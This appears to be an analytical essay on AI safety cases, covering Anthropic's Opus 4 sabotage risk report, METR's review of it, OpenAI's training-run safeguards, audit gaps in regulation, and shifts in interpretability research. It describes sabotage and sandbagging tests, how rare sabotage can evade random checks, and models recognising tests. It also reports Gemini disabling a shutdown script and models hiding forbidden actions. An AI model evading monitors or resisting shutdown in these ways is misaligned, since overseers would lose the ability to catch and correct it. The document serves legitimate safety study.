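A developer lists its findings in a system card, but in a safety argument it also has to explain what those findings together imply about the model's safety. Anthropic's first attempt at something like an affirmative case, in 2025, made no significant use of internal evidence. Two researchers have since argued that laws are now based on assumptions about AI that nobody can verify from behaviour alone. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to understand models completely.

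### Anthropic's practice case

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to writing an affirmative case once a model passes a certain capability threshold. According to the text Bowman and colleagues quote, Anthropic must identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced those risks to acceptable levels. The case should cover the model's capabilities, its alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the overall reasoning. Internal evidence could count as evidence about alignment, but this wording doesn't require it, so Anthropic could meet the commitment without examining the model's internals.

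Bowman and colleagues published a practice case for Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, when no Anthropic model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had never prepared a complete case of this kind, and the team knew of none from any other leading developer. They called theirs a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a preset level. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They didn't think they understood the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a probability, so their conclusion can't be compared with a numerical target like the one in Buhl and colleagues' example.

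A group inside Anthropic reviewed the argument, as did METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

In the full report, Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on three claims about the model.

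| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | Internal evidence | Verdict of METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at very complex tasks | Capability tests, everyday use, similarity to earlier models | None reported | Agrees |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Tests of its ability to sabotage, observed behaviour | None reported | Mostly agrees |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations | Behavioural tests, monitoring, audits of model organisms | None of significance | Mostly agrees |

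The claim about complex tasks rests on the model's limited capability. Opus 4 often made clear mistakes when it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes. It got some two- and three-digit sums wrong and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model was faking these limits, partly because earlier models had similar ones. If Anthropic had never deployed similar models, it would have hoped to rely more on internal evidence for this claim.

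The claim about hidden reasoning also rests mostly on tests of capability. In one test, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful side task alongside an innocent one without a monitor noticing. When it could reason in writing first, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. Its attempts were generally either obvious often enough for a monitor to catch or good enough to count as real work.

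In a third test, the model had to misbehave rarely enough to escape occasional checks but often enough to misbehave at least once. For example, suppose a model does 100 tasks and its overseers check a random tenth. If it sabotages every task, they will almost certainly catch it. If it sabotages each task with a one-in-40 chance, it has about a 70% chance of sabotaging something without their noticing. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the versions of this test most like real use. But Anthropic warned that better prompting might noticeably improve the model's results on all three tests.

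The claim about goals rests on behaviour and monitoring. Anthropic ran well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test, and people spent hundreds of hours testing the model by interacting with it. The model showed clear signs of recognising a test in about 5% of the automated audit conversations, and its behaviour changed little when it did. Anthropic also took some reassurance from its blind audits, in which similar methods had found planted flaws. The conclusion doesn't depend on tools that examine a model's internals, which Anthropic didn't use "in any significant way". Anthropic expected such tools to offer firmer assurance in future against models that deliberately undermine their tests.

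The three claims are not independent. The search for dangerous goals is convincing only if Opus 4 could not have hidden them, and one reason to think it couldn't is that it was unreliable at complex tasks.

A more capable model would therefore weaken the whole argument. Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests and safeguards. It decided that the argument covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first model whose system card reported internal evidence.

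Even for Opus 4, the evidence against long, secret plans was stronger than the evidence against single harmful acts. Anthropic examined nine routes to catastrophe and was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm its developer. This route was also the furthest from causing a catastrophe directly.

### What METR doubted

METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but concealing a bad goal or recognising a test might be simple enough to do without written reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests making it obvious. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

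Training might also have taught the model to leave such thoughts out. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and has moved away from this kind of training in newer models. In safety-case terms, the finding was an undermining defeater, because it gave a reason to trust the written reasoning less as evidence.

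METR was also less impressed by the blind audits. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and some of the auditors could search the training data. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rarer or more sophisticated flaw.

Internal evidence would be most useful for the unwritten reasoning that worried METR, but METR's recommendations didn't ask for any. METR suggested keeping better records of incidents, testing the monitors on model organisms, measuring how well models can tell tests from real use, and avoiding unnecessary pressure on written reasoning. These requests are sensible, and most are easier to meet than a request for a reliable detector of hidden goals. But they leave unwritten reasoning unobserved, so the safety argument still depends on the model being too weak to do much with it.

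That dependence has become a bigger problem. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do enough computation between visible word fragments to reason about complex matters such as sandbagging, but Anthropic's answers are not public. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An argument like the one for Opus 4 would be much harder to make for such a model.

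### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Anthropic's practice case was about models already in use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should also have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. An argument written just before release would come too late if a model did harm during training. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants.

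Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of technical safeguards:

- *Training.* People and automated systems review the training data, and agents repair flawed tasks that a model could exploit for a high score. Researchers also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment.* The model works in a secured environment that testers repeatedly try to break, and the developer keeps records of its actions that nobody can alter.
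- *Monitoring.* Monitors should have a low miss rate for known kinds of misalignment. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause addresses a gap in Anthropic's 2024 sketch, which tacitly assumed that people would respond to an alarm in time. The guidelines also require someone outside the group that wrote the safety argument to look for flaws in it, assess the risk separately, and write a dissent report. Haddon-Cave found that writers of military safety cases tended not to look for such flaws themselves. After the dissent report, senior leaders review the argument, and each can veto the run.

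None of the measures in Bu's account involves reading a model's activations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has a similar emphasis. It describes secure environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour when staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

This is a reasonable choice for an argument based mainly on outside controls, because such an argument requires less understanding of the model than one based on trust. But monitors that read a model's writing become less useful as the model writes down less of its thinking. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors built for known kinds of misalignment may also miss new kinds, even if their measured miss rate is low.

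### Seth and Sankarapu on the audit gap

Developers choose what evidence goes into their own safety arguments, but governments increasingly have expectations too. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, including 17 that 13 jurisdictions had adopted or strengthened since 2019. They argue that these rules now call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, although the usual evidence is about behaviour and documentation. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or a bias, but not that it has no hidden objective, for the reason Santos-Grueiro formalised.

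To compare the rules, Seth and Sankarapu rank access to a model on a five-step scale. An auditor might see only the model's behaviour, or also its documentation, some of its internals, or all of them, and the highest step is access from within the state. For each rule $i$, $A_i$ is the level of access that the accepted evidence seems to assume, and $V_i$ is the level that independent evaluators can normally get. The *audit gap* exists whenever

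$$V_i < A_i.$$

They think better access arrangements could close the gap for the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models. For California's SB-53, they think the necessary access isn't available at scale. An earlier California bill, SB-1047, would have required outsiders to assess safety and imposed civil penalties, but the governor vetoed it. They think SB-53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of checking them. Singapore's AI Verify does best, because behavioural tests can check much of what it covers.

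The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text, and they concede that a developer can comply with a law even if no outsider can verify its claims. Legislators might require a documented risk assessment without assuming that anyone can prove a model has no hidden objectives. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what legislators intended.

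Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if independent parties can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim can still be true. By this definition, parts of Anthropic's case for Opus 4 look fragile even though METR agreed with its conclusion. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown, and could interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

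### Three kinds of internal evidence for auditors

To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers give independent evaluators three kinds of internal evidence:

- A linear probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question.
- *Activation patching*, in which researchers replace activations in a running model with others to find out which components the behaviour depends on.
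- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the relevant direction or circuit emerged during that training.

In a pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. An evaluator would then try to reproduce all three results inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The evaluator would have a fixed budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

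An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. For the probe, Seth and Sankarapu suggest an AUROC of at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios it hasn't seen. A probe that meets this minimum may still miss many cases. If its scores for scenarios with and without concealment follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the concealment cases when its false-alarm rate is 1%. With an AUROC of 0.999, it would miss only about 2%. A safety case would therefore also need a limit on the miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

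The pilot also excludes the claims that prompted it. It accepts only claims that an evaluator can settle with a set of test examples, such as whether the model refuses certain requests. Nobody has a set of examples that would settle whether a model has a hidden objective. A successful pilot would be valuable because it would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would leave the most difficult claims unverified.

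Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own", and think probes and small-scale patching are practical now only for models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They also consider the objection that their plan might replace fragile behavioural evidence with equally fragile internal evidence, and answer that three different methods are unlikely to mislead in the same way. That may be too optimistic if all three measure the same misleading direction, or if a developer trains its model to pass the tests. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims developers are asked to support rather than accept weaker evidence.

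They also list findings that would change their minds, such as evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence. AuditBench partly supports this possibility, since its best tool only prompted the model, but that tool failed too often for its successes to count as routine.

### DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. The team was disappointed by progress towards that goal, both its own and other people's. Existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and the work of agents. Superposition remained a problem, and the errors left by learned dictionaries showed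 no sign of going away.

The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be or what a given error implied, although a lower error looked like progress. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful intent, where features did worse than the team had predicted. It now wants projects to have a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones.

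Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can do useful safety work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. Their main example is the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that the model's rate of misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. The best method used a single steering direction made from one contrasting pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

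Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour doesn't involve its internals. The team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, they suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation.

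Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand for the team's work than with disappointment. Claude and other models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. The team also worried that people would catch fewer problems by reading what models write as the models did more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

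Developers may therefore give internal evidence more weight in their safety arguments even if it doesn't become much more reliable. For Opus 4, Anthropic could rely on the model's inability to hide what it was doing. If a later model can hide what it is doing, its developer will have to give more weight to internal evidence, strengthen its outside controls, or accept that it can't argue the model is safe.

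### The case for the older aim

Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon. One commenter on the DeepMind team's announcement argued that people seldom know in advance what a fundamental discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the pragmatic view "quietly broken", but accepts that it is hard to win support for slow, uncertain work on understanding when people expect powerful AI soon.

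Nanda and colleagues concede much of this. They can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and they agree that some of the field should keep working on basic science. But they think the next researcher to join would usually do more good on a practical problem. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast earlier in 2025. The interviewer, Wiblin, summed up Nanda's view as that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

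Cammarata has since proposed, as a working hypothesis, that networks were never as tangled as researchers believed. If so, some of the disappointment may have come from studying learned dictionaries instead of the networks' own neurons. Cammarata now thinks the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than feared, which challenges one of the main reasons for giving up on the ambitious approach.

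Safety cases are another reason to keep pursuing the older aim. Researchers can score a proxy task only if they know what success looks like, but a claim that a model has no hidden objective also covers flaws that nobody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues similarly warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but still miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.
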